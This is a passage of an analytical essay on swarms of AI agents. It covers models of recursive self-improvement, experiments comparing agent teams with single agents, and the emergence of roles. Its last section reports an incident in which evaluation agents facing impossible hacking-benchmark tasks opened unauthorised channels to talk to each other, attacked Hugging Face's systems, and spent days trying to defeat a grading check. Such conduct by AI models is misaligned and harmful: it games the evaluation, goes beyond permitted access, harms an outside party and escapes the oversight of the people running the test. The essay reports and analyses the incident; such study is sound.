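| 100% or more | 3 months | 34 months | Full acceleration |
| 68% | 6 months | 44 months | Slower acceleration |
| 41% | 12 months | 60 months | Steady exponential growth |
| None | 48 months | 135 months | Progress fades |

The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases and shows what would happen if the ceiling never moved. By the start of the fifth doubling, the laboratory would have 16 times as many AI researchers but could use no more of them than at the beginning. If the ceiling rose by 41 per cent with each doubling, the laboratory could use four times as many as at the beginning, just enough to keep pace with the growing difficulty. The other three-quarters of its researchers would be surplus.

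In Trammell's model, the historical estimates alone can't show that a loop on a fixed stock of chips will explode. If the quality of AI algorithms has grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, both his model and the standard one predict no explosion. If quality has grown faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are therefore compatible with any of his three cases.

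Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. The ceiling limits only what a lab can gain from having more researchers, and automation could speed up research in other ways. Each agent could become more intelligent and better at judging which experiments to run. Some economic models suggest that technology would benefit greatly if researchers didn't leave to start rival companies, and AI agents presumably won't. Although copies of one model now think too much alike, Trammell expects further training to eventually make teams of agents more varied than human teams.

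The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, as Trammell acknowledges. The model gives a good reason to doubt forecasts that multiply the number of AI researchers without limit, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is close. If a swarm could use a billion researchers productively, the ceiling would have little effect until AI had already changed a great deal.

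### When speed becomes capability

People who argue that a runaway is possible can accept that swarms mainly provide speed and still claim that speed is enough to cause one. Understanding AI points out that people can turn speed into capability in some fields, and that AI research may be the most important of them. If a swarm finds out what makes AI models more intelligent, the next model will be more intelligent even though the swarm's own agents don't improve. A laboratory that fits a year's worth of experiments into a month can use the results to train its next model while a slower rival is still running the experiments.

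This is a good reply to Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence, because an agent that can't solve a problem today might help build one that can. But it doesn't remove the limits on speed. The laboratory still has to wait for its experiments to finish, and the next model has to improve research enough to offset the growing difficulty.

Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't think parallel agents will make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold improvement. Ord's range implies at least a 100-fold speed-up from 10,000 agents. The estimates differ partly because Ord compares a swarm with a single agent, while a company already has many researchers and agents at work. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, tripling the pace of an existing group would take about five to nine times as many agents, provided they had enough chips for their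 experiments.

AI research may also be easier to divide among agents than the tasks behind Ord's estimate. Understanding AI cites work by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that teams of agents helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. AI research often involves such tasks, so its λ could be above Ord's range.

The kind of improvement the swarm finds also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that make models more capable from gains that let them run on less compute. Only the second kind increases the number of automated researchers that a given stock of chips can run, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers. In the paper's model, better capabilities raise the limit on what automated research can do, but research approaches that limit only as the chips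 become able to support more work. A swarm that used all its speed to make the next model more capable, but not more efficient, could leave the loop with too few researchers.

For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each new model must also make research sufficiently more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) roughly estimates that Anthropic would reach this threshold if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made research 15 per cent more productive. It suggests, based on the last two years of progress, that the actual gain is currently smaller, but describes many of its estimates as highly uncertain.

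There is some evidence on the other side. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess, from a report on Anthropic's internal progress, that perhaps 80 per cent of the company's current acceleration is due to AI. The report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it. If the guess is right, AI is already making AI research faster, but the cause could be better models rather than more agents. A faster pace now also doesn't show that each later improvement will come sooner than the last.

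Noahpinion also reports Patel's argument that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics AI is unusually good at, where great persistence turns up many easy discoveries. If he is right, thousands of agents could each pursue a different idea with little need to coordinate. But if the important discoveries depend on one another, most of those agents would have to wait for earlier results.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could help to settle this. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period. They could see at what size extra agents mostly duplicated work or added coordination work. They could also repeat the test with better scaffolds and coordination tools to measure how far that limit moved.

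A larger group gets further, and so reaches harder problems. Its progress could level off because the agents were getting in one another's way or because the easy improvements had run out. Trammell stresses that the experiment must separate these two causes. One way would be to time each group to the same level of efficiency, so that all of them face the same problems.

He also suggests studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently, a large swarm could have found many at the same time. If they help only in combination, agents would probably have had to find them in sequence, so adding more agents would have saved much less time.

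## What is measured when agents are added to a task

Researchers have tried parts of the experiment that Trammell proposes. They compared how one agent, several agents and a hundred agents did on the same task. Some found that teams did far better than a single agent, and others found that teams did worse. The findings conflict partly because the researchers held different things constant.

### Three ways to compare a team with one agent

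Suppose ten agents work on a program for an hour and end up with a faster version than one agent produces in the same hour. The team used ten times as much labour. A single agent might have done as well in ten hours, and so might the luckiest of ten agents that never exchanged a message. Each possibility calls for a different comparison:

| What the researchers hold equal | What they learn |
|---|---|
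| Elapsed time | Whether a team gets further by a deadline, whatever it costs |
| Total computing power or money | Whether a budget goes further when several agents share it |
| Budget per agent | Whether agents that communicate do better than the same number working separately |

When each agent has the same budget, the fair comparison for a team is the best result from the same number of agents working separately, because extra attempts help even without cooperation. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If five separate attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, a random attempt averages 5.4, the better of two random attempts averages 7.1, and the best of all five is 9. Picking the best requires some way to recognise it, such as a program that scores each attempt.

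In one experiment in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team's advantage over a single agent depended on whether the two were compared after equal time or equal spending. Both tried to speed up software that runs a language model on Mac computers. After 20 hours, the team had made the software 8.3 per cent faster and was clearly ahead, but it had spent $509 and the single agent only $200. The team had spent its first $200 after eight hours, and by then its gain was 5.6 per cent, close to what the single agent achieved with the same money in 20 hours.

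On another task, speeding up code for an AMD chip, the team did better than the single agent even on the same budget. After each had spent $300, the team had made the code 2.13 times as fast and the single agent 1.65 times. Both used Claude Opus 5.5.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) measures how much a team's score rises above a single agent's for each extra dollar the team spends. By this measure, adding worker agents helps most at the stage that delays the rest of the task.

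### From one agent to a hundred

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes results from tests of groups of up to 100 agents. Understanding AI reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and the gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

After two hours, the 100 agents had done 200 agent-hours of work and the ten agents only 20, so the early lead reflects a tenfold difference in labour as well as a difference in team size. The later results are better evidence about ability, and they suggest that most of the agents beyond the first ten only saved time.

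Wang and colleagues kept the labour constant at 100 agents running for 12 hours each and changed only how the agents were grouped. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 tasks that included formal mathematics, machine learning, writing fast code for chips and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Teams had no manager or assigned roles, and their members posted notes on a shared forum. A program scored every solution.

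On 10 of the 12 tasks, the best of ten teams, each with ten agents, beat the best of 100 agents working separately. Averaged over all 12, the teams scored 27 per cent higher. On the formal mathematics task, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100, lower than the average team's 23.2 and the best team's 54.8.

Some of a team's advantage over a single agent comes from making more attempts. On a machine-learning task, classifying the points in a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Making ten attempts therefore accounts for 17 of the 27 points gained, and communication for the other 10. On 4 of the 12 tasks, the average team of ten did not beat the best of ten separate agents.

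Wang and colleagues also put all 100 agents into one team on four of the tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the single team on all four, by 8 to 30 per cent, and on two tasks the single team scored below the best of 100 separate agents. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 members. Each team size had only one to five runs. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read, so a better forum might let larger teams do well.

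Dochkina tested larger groups, of up to 256 agents. On her simplest tasks, self-organising groups running GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.964 with 64 members and 0.967 with 256. She accurately describes this as scaling without loss of quality, but the extra 192 agents also brought no measurable gain. About 45 per cent of agents in the largest groups chose not to take part. The test also left almost no room for improvement, because the AI judge already gave groups of 64 nearly full marks.

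Small increases in team size can also have little effect. Tak and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they increased their discussion groups from three agents to five, although agents that began with a wrong answer corrected it slightly more often (38.7 per cent of the time, up from 35.1 per cent).

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications. This is the team size at which each agent used the fewest tokens, and it is not a measure of quality. Total token use kept rising with team size, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall.

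### Why one large team can fall behind several small ones

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the best of N attempts, where an attempt may be the work of one agent or of a whole team. Let μ be the average score of an attempt and σ the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve:

expected best score = μ + σ × a(N)

The factor a(N) grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Grouping 100 agents into teams of ten leaves only a tenth as many attempts, but the average score is much higher.

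A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from the variation between attempts. It can win only if its average score is higher than the best score among ten small teams. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, and was less accurate where the scores were far from a bell curve.

A larger team doesn't necessarily have a higher average, because its members copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think copying helps a small team by spreading good ideas quickly, but draws a large one towards a single approach.

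A large group can also fail by splitting. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) hid a national flag and showed each agent only a small piece of it. The agents, all running the older model GPT-4o, exchanged messages in pairs and tried to identify the country. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents. Smaller groups were more likely to agree on the wrong country, while larger ones often split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one example, four agents had too little evidence to recognise the French flag, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

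A larger group is more likely to hold decisive evidence, but also misleading evidence. Suppose one piece in five clearly identifies the right country and one in fifty clearly points to a rival (the figures are invented). Four agents have a 59 per cent chance of holding at least one decisive piece and an 8 per cent chance of holding at least one misleading piece. For 16 agents the chances are 97 and 28 per cent, and for 64 they are almost 100 and 73 per cent. Agents with a clear piece tend to keep their opinion and the others copy what they hear, so the group can stay divided between the two countries.

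In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, misleading pieces make accuracy fall as the group grows only if the undecided agents also have some tendency to favour the wrong country. When eight agents could all see one another's reports, prompts that told them how to weigh those reports raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about real swarms from a toy model, and the figure of 16 probably has no significance outside the game.

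### Tasks that only a team finished

The Claude Opus 5.5 results fit the view that adding agents mainly saves time. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a team can also do things its members cannot do alone. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves.

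The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and shared findings through a common folder, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent had the same limit on moves, whether it played in a team or alone. The table gives the share of attempts that finished every level, averaged across 25 games.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the separate agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
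| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The teams of five completed only four of the games. In one of these, LP85, none of 64 agents playing alone succeeded, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. After 64 failures, a lone agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, but even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five agents playing separately would succeed is less than a quarter.

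This doesn't prove that no single agent could solve LP85. The team of five had five times as many moves as a lone agent and could combine what it learned from them. Park and colleagues compared the team with many separate attempts, each starting with no knowledge of the game, rather than with one agent given the whole team's moves. They also note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on the benchmark, so using a better model made far more of these games solvable than adding four copies of Sonnet 4.6 did.

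The teams, whose agents communicated, used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. But matching the results of a team of five with separate agents would have taken 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. The separate agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, and then the teams overtook them.

Park and colleagues also gave teams of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits, while keeping its accuracy at 99.4 per cent or above. The best team reduced it to 1,957 bytes. The best agent working separately, also with 96 hours, reached 3,160 bytes, and the best earlier human solution was 2,461 bytes.

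Wang and colleagues also found that adding a second agent could improve results more than giving one agent extra time. On their network task, a single agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, the same total labour as one agent working for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's because they concern different team sizes. The first few extra agents may help a team reach results that one agent would rarely or never reach, while the ninetieth agent mostly helps it reach them sooner.

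### When a team gets no extra computing power

Teams of agents look less impressive when they must share the computing budget of a single agent. Each extra agent then leaves fewer tokens for the others. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they compared a single agent with agents working separately, agents working as peers, teams under a coordinator, and teams that combined a coordinator with peer collaboration.

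In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, the performance of teams of agents ranged from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent to 70 per cent worse. When a single agent already solved more than 45 per cent of the problems in a set, adding agents tended to lower the score, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. A statistical formula based on features of the task and the team explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the cases kept back for testing.

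*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With an equal number of calls to the model, tuning raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points for a single agent and 11.2 for a team, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team only tied with the single agent even when it used two to three times as much computing power. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes research that also attributes most of the apparent advantage of teams to extra computing power, with important exceptions.

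Companies often publish comparisons in which the team of agents may use more tokens than the single agent. On BrowseComp, a web-search test on which Anthropic found token use to be very important, the company's newer models have gained more from working in teams than its older ones. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card and the others from R&D World (2026).

| Model | Single agent | Team | Share of the single agent's failures removed |
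|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

All three models were far above the 45 per cent threshold and still benefited, which is possible because a team with a larger budget doesn't have to take tokens away from its members. The trend may mean that newer models cooperate better, or that the later teams used more tokens.

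Researchers also disagree about whether a team should have a manager. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' tests, separate agents amplified individual errors about 17-fold, while a coordinator that checked the work limited this to about four-fold. But on the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues give results, teams of ten with a manager scored below both leaderless teams and separate agents at every budget. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

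A likely reason for the difference is that a program scored every solution in Wang and colleagues' tasks, so their agents didn't need a manager to tell them whether an idea had worked. Without such a program, someone has to catch mistakes before the rest of the team builds on them.

### The Navier–Stokes run

These experiments were all much smaller than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, in which about 10,000 agents did about 100 agent-years of work in 88 hours. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. That averages about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent.

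The agents may not have worked as one team. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that the system divided them into groups whose members could communicate with one another. If so, the run may have resembled Wang and colleagues' many small teams more than their single team of 100.

OpenAI did not repeat the run with fewer agents, because running thousands of agents is expensive. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates for a different model, 1,000 agents would have taken about 12 to 18 days instead of four, and used between a third and half as much labour.

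Before this run, nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which also describe fluid flow. They succeeded too, but OpenAI had chosen that problem as an easier one, so we can't tell from the two runs what the other 9,900 agents added. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens and included attempts at several other famous problems. Success on one of several problems is weaker evidence of what a swarm can usually do than success on a problem chosen in advance.

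Brown gave most of the credit to the unreleased model that the agents ran on, and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". His figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and credit is hard to divide when a result may have needed both a strong model and many agents. Still, his view carries some weight because he was playing down his own field, which he had good reason to promote.

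In September 2026, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. OpenAI had published a 165-page written version and a translation into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Another AI model produced the translation in 17 hours. Mathematicians still have to establish that the proof is correct and that it solves the exact problem posed by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute considers a proof only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI does not plan to claim the prize.

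The Minecraft test has the same limitation as the Navier–Stokes run. Its 50 agents, which apparently ran GPT-6.1 Sol, illustrate how coordination can take over a group's time, but Tom's Hardware lists the effect of swarm size among the open questions. Without a colony of five or ten agents for comparison, nobody can tell whether 50 was too many.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Teams gain most when agents can work on separate parts of a task and combine the results easily. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' tests, the largest improvement over a single agent, 80.8 per cent, came from teams with a coordinator doing financial analysis. Teams of peers did 9.2 per cent better than a single agent at searching the web. On planning tasks in a game, where each step limits what can come next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams were also poorly suited to tasks that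 required many different tools, because each agent had too few tokens left to use the tools well.

Adding agents to a programming task can help or hurt. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that two agents sharing the work did worse than one on CooperBench, a test of teamwork in programming. But teams did well on two of the three tasks in which Wang and colleagues had agents write fast code for chips. In those two tasks, each agent could write a complete program and borrow ideas from the others, so the agents didn't have to fit half-finished pieces of work together.

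Teams also do better when agents can check their progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents cannot reliably tell which of two partial solutions is better, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than the better of two working separately. Creative work may be an exception, since its results are hard to score. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) reports that teams of agents did better than single agents on six problems that called for new ideas.

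The size of the task matters as well. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes tests in which agents planned routes through buildings. In one set of 40 runs, a team met the target for quality in 39, a single agent in 32 and the best of three separate agents in 31. On a larger version, the team succeeded in 19 runs, the best of six separate agents in 16 and the single agent in 9. In the first set, however, three separate agents finished their search in about four and a half minutes, while the team took seven.

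Training agents to collaborate could change which tasks gain from added agents and which lose. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) reports that prompting agents to work together did not consistently improve their results, but that agents trained to collaborate did much better than a single trained agent on tasks that divide well. Most of the teams in the larger experiments relied on prompts and shared files, so those experiments may understate what agents trained for teamwork could do.

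The closest evidence for AI research comes from six of Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks, which involved machine learning or writing code for the chips it uses. Ten teams of ten agents achieved a better top score than 100 separate agents on four of the six, by 9 to 40 per cent, and did slightly worse on the other two. In all six, a program could score a solution during a 12-hour session, so the results don't show how much a team would help with choices that only a full training run can test.

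## Whether large-scale coordination can appear suddenly

The experiments so far varied the number of agents and measured what they achieved. A group of fixed size could also change abruptly, if members that had been getting in one another's way began to divide up the work. Similarly, when water cools below its freezing point, the same molecules lock into an ordered pattern. Physicists call this a phase transition, and Puelma Touzel (2026) argues in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* that a population of AI agents could go through one.

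### A game in which it pays to differ

Puelma Touzel's model describes simple, imaginary agents that meet in pairs. At each meeting, each agent chooses to go or defer. The table gives one agent's payoff.

| | The other agent goes | The other agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| This agent goes | −1 | 6 |
| This agent defers | 2 | 3 |

Two programming agents that share a file are in much the same position. If both edit it, they spoil each other's work, and if both wait, little gets done. They do best on average when one edits and the other waits.

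If the agents can't tell who should go, the stable outcome is for each to go at random half the time, which earns them 2.5 each on average. (They would earn 3 each if both always deferred, but then either could get 6 by going.) With a signal that tells one to go and the other to defer, they average 4, so roles can add at most 1.5 each per meeting.

The signal comes from the agents' past choices, not from an orchestrator. Each agent keeps a slowly fading record of its choices, which other agents can read imperfectly. When two agents meet, each compares its record with the other's. The one that seems to have gone more often goes again, and the other defers. Each then adds its new choice to its record.

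At first, the records differ only by chance. An agent that has gone slightly more often than the others is slightly more likely to go again, which makes its record more distinctive. These differences grow into lasting roles only if new choices reinforce them faster than the records fade.

### The threshold

Puelma Touzel combines the conditions for this into one number, the loop gain:

loop gain = persistence of the records × skill at reading them × clarity of the signal × strength of the convention

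A convention is a shared rule about who does what in a certain kind of situation. It becomes stronger when the agents that follow it do well. If the gain of this feedback loop is below 1, the differences between agents fade and they keep choosing more or less at random. If it is above 1, the differences grow until the agents split into those that usually go and those that usually defer.

If the gain is 0.8, halving the noise in the signals doubles it to 1.6, which takes the population across the threshold. An operator could get the same result by pairing agents from opposite ends of the range instead of at random, which also doubles the gain because their records are easier to tell apart. Pairing each agent only with agents like itself reduces the gain to zero.

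Puelma Touzel concludes that an operator could cross the threshold by improving messages and routing, without changing any agent. Tests of individual agents would then miss the change. Puelma Touzel applies the model to the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Cursor's redesigned swarm also improved without a change of AI model, but its engineers planned the division of labour, while the agents in Puelma Touzel's model develop their own.

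An observer who could read the agents' records might detect the change before it happened. Chance differences last longer as the gain approaches 1, so the records become more varied. In the model, their variance is twice the baseline at a gain of 0.5 and ten times the baseline at 0.9. This warning would help only if the gain rose slowly enough to measure. The observer would also need the operator's permission to read the records, and Puelma Touzel thinks operators have no incentive to give it.

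### Why roles might appear one by one or all at once

A real population would have many conventions. A convention might settle who writes code and who reviews it, or who plans and who carries out the plan. Each convention takes hold when its own loop gain passes 1, so a strong convention takes hold before a weak one. The table shows three invented sets of four conventions each. The overall gain is the loop gain of a convention with strength 1.

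| Strengths of the four conventions | Overall gain at which each takes hold |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 1, 1/13, 1/13, 1/13 | 1, 13, 13, 13 |

With equal strengths, a tiny improvement in messaging could bring in every role at once. With strengths that halve each time, the roles appear one by one, and an observer could predict the later ones from the earlier ones. The last set is the most likely to mislead an observer, because one role appears, then no others appear for a long time, and then the rest appear together. Someone who only counted roles might think during the gap that the process had ended.

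In this model, "sudden" means that large-scale coordination appears within a small rise in the gain. How many hours or days that takes would depend on how quickly the operator improved the messaging and how quickly the agents' records changed.

Even in the most sudden version, coordination jumps only once, so a population could organise itself very abruptly without starting a self-sustaining loop. The payoffs of the game limit what coordination can add, and the population settles once its roles have formed. Success does strengthen conventions, which is a form of feedback, but Puelma Touzel had to limit their strength because nothing else in the equations would have stopped it from growing. The agents never get better at reading signals, and they never design other agents.

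### What crude agents cannot sustain

The agents' skill is one of the factors in the loop gain. If agents choose at random, their skill is zero, and so is the gain, however clear the signals are. For any given level of noise and persistence of records, there is a minimum skill below which agents cannot sustain roles, however they are paired. Puelma Touzel calls this minimum an irreducible cognitive floor.

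The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because the floor falls if the operator makes the signals clearer or the records last longer. "Skill" here means only how reliably an agent works out its role from noisy signals, and an agent can double it by taking four readings of the other agent's record instead of one. A language model that is poor at mathematics might still do this well.

A second limit is on how many roles agents can sustain. Puelma Touzel puts it informally: "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization." The remark is based on an analogy with neural networks that store memories, which can hold many more patterns if they distinguish sharply between them. In the formula Puelma Touzel borrows, the maximum number of conventions rises exponentially with how sharply agents respond to differences. If an agent's record has ten dimensions, for example, one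 step up in sharpness can raise the maximum from 10 conventions to 100.

If language models followed the same formula, a moderately better model could support a much larger organisation. Dochkina's experiments are weak evidence for this, since letting agents choose their own roles improved results with a stronger model and worsened them with a weaker one. But her groups were small, and nobody knows how to measure the formula's "sharpness" in a language model.

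### How far the model has support

Puelma Touzel tested the model only in simulations. In one, 2,500 agents had three conventions of different strengths, and as the feedback increased, the roles appeared one at a time at about the predicted points. The simulated agents follow the model's own rules, so this result mostly checks the mathematics and is not evidence that language-model agents behave the same way.

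The model also assumes that agents present their records honestly, that no new conventions appear, and that agents have no lasting network of partners. Puelma Touzel warns that language models depart from rational choice in ways the theory does not describe, and doesn't expect the theory to fit them without changes. A proper test would give language-model agents lasting memories and tasks on which they do better by acting differently from one another, then slowly improve the signals between them. If the theory is right, stable roles should appear around a predictable point as the signals improve.

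### The Hugging Face incident

Puelma Touzel cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a case of agents finding ways to coordinate without anyone telling them to. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe the attack in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant each agent to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways round the rules, and some found a channel for exchanging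 messages without permission.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evening of 8 July | An agent with an impossible task posts the first message on what becomes the main message board |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| About 10 hours after the board opened | A new agent takes over the first agent's notes and starts to coordinate others |
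| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches more agents, and many of them join |
| Afternoon of 11 July | Roughly 700 agents are taking part in the attack |
| Early on 12 July | Many agents stop at the same time, including all 11 of the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

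The board grew very fast at first, then slowed. It gained 53 active agents in its first three hours and 23 in the next three, while new messages fell from 1,188 to 765. The later growth came with the new launches. This pattern suggests that the board quickly reached the agents that could find it and then needed new launches to keep growing. In a self-sustaining process, growth would have sped up without them.

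The most abrupt change was in what the agents were working on. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, as hundreds dropped other projects to join. They could switch so quickly because they already had a shared board, a common problem and several agents used to assigning work.

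### Who gave out the work

The agent that took over on 9 July had the same task as the founder of the board and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of the board's total during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on the first day and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

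Its influence went further than its own messages, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. Even at the top of that range, most agents on the board would have had no known assignment from its chain of command.

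Several agents coordinated the attack, including the one that had first managed to run programs on Hugging Face's servers. They divided the work into "lanes" and assigned agents to them, although many agents instead picked a lane that was already active. The arrangement was somewhere between the fixed hierarchies that companies design and a group of equals. Agents gained authority by having something useful to offer, such as a discovery or a large remaining budget.

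The messages themselves suggest that sharing information took up more of the board than giving orders. These are the shares of the roughly 70,000 messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort by content, leaving out files:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 27% |
| Results | 10% |
| Coordination | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 4% |

Some assignments may count as requests, so the figure for coordination is probably a little low.

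### Duplicated effort and new rules

Agents often repeated one another's work. The main coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Agents also overwrote one another's changes, as the planners in Cursor's old swarm had done, and some expressed frustration when this ruined their plans.

The agents invented rules to deal with such problems. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off or veto a proposal. In one team, only one agent had permission to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner stopped replying, a teammate looked at how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and took over the file again.

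On another occasion, an agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone objected. It waited about 40 seconds, received no objections and went ahead. The rule was the same, but other agents didn't have enough time to read the message and reply.

Useful conventions took time to spread, even among agents that could read the same board. One agent created a personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox. At first, only a few agents with the same task used the second one. About eight hours after the second attempt, an agent elsewhere on the board saw a mailbox and copied the idea, and many agents later used mailboxes.

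The agents also began to sign messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents had adopted signatures by the end of 13 July, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These rules resemble the institutions that Evans and colleagues expect large groups of agents to need. The rules appeared within days, while human institutions often take generations to develop. However, the models had learned about mailboxes, vetoes and digital signatures from human writing, so the agents didn't have to invent these ideas, but they did recognise when one would help and persuade others to use it.

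### What the group could do that one agent could not

The agents mainly aimed to find a general way of getting a pass mark on the impossible tasks. They had not found one by the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, but they did reach several intermediate goals that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even given a long time.

Working as a group gave the agents more ability as well as speed, because a group could do experiments that risked ending the run of the agent that tried them. A lone agent that shuts itself down can't use what it has learned, but the other members of a group can. The main coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters persuaded them to volunteer. When one volunteer stopped responding during an experiment, the others were warning everyone within minutes not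 to repeat its mistake.

The volunteers may have given up more than they realised. Within hours of the first message, the group had worked out an answer that would have earned full marks. But its members had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a further check, which OpenAI had not included, would reject the answer. The agents spent days trying to get round this check. Several volunteers thought it had already ruined their own chances, so the sacrifice seemed small to them.

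Agents on the board were better at correcting mistakes that they could test. One agent used very little data to predict when the next wave of restarts in their working environments would come, and others quickly pointed out that the prediction had failed. The agents could not easily test their belief about the check, because an agent's run ended once it submitted an answer. There were more than a thousand agents, but so many shared this misreading that their number did little to correct it.

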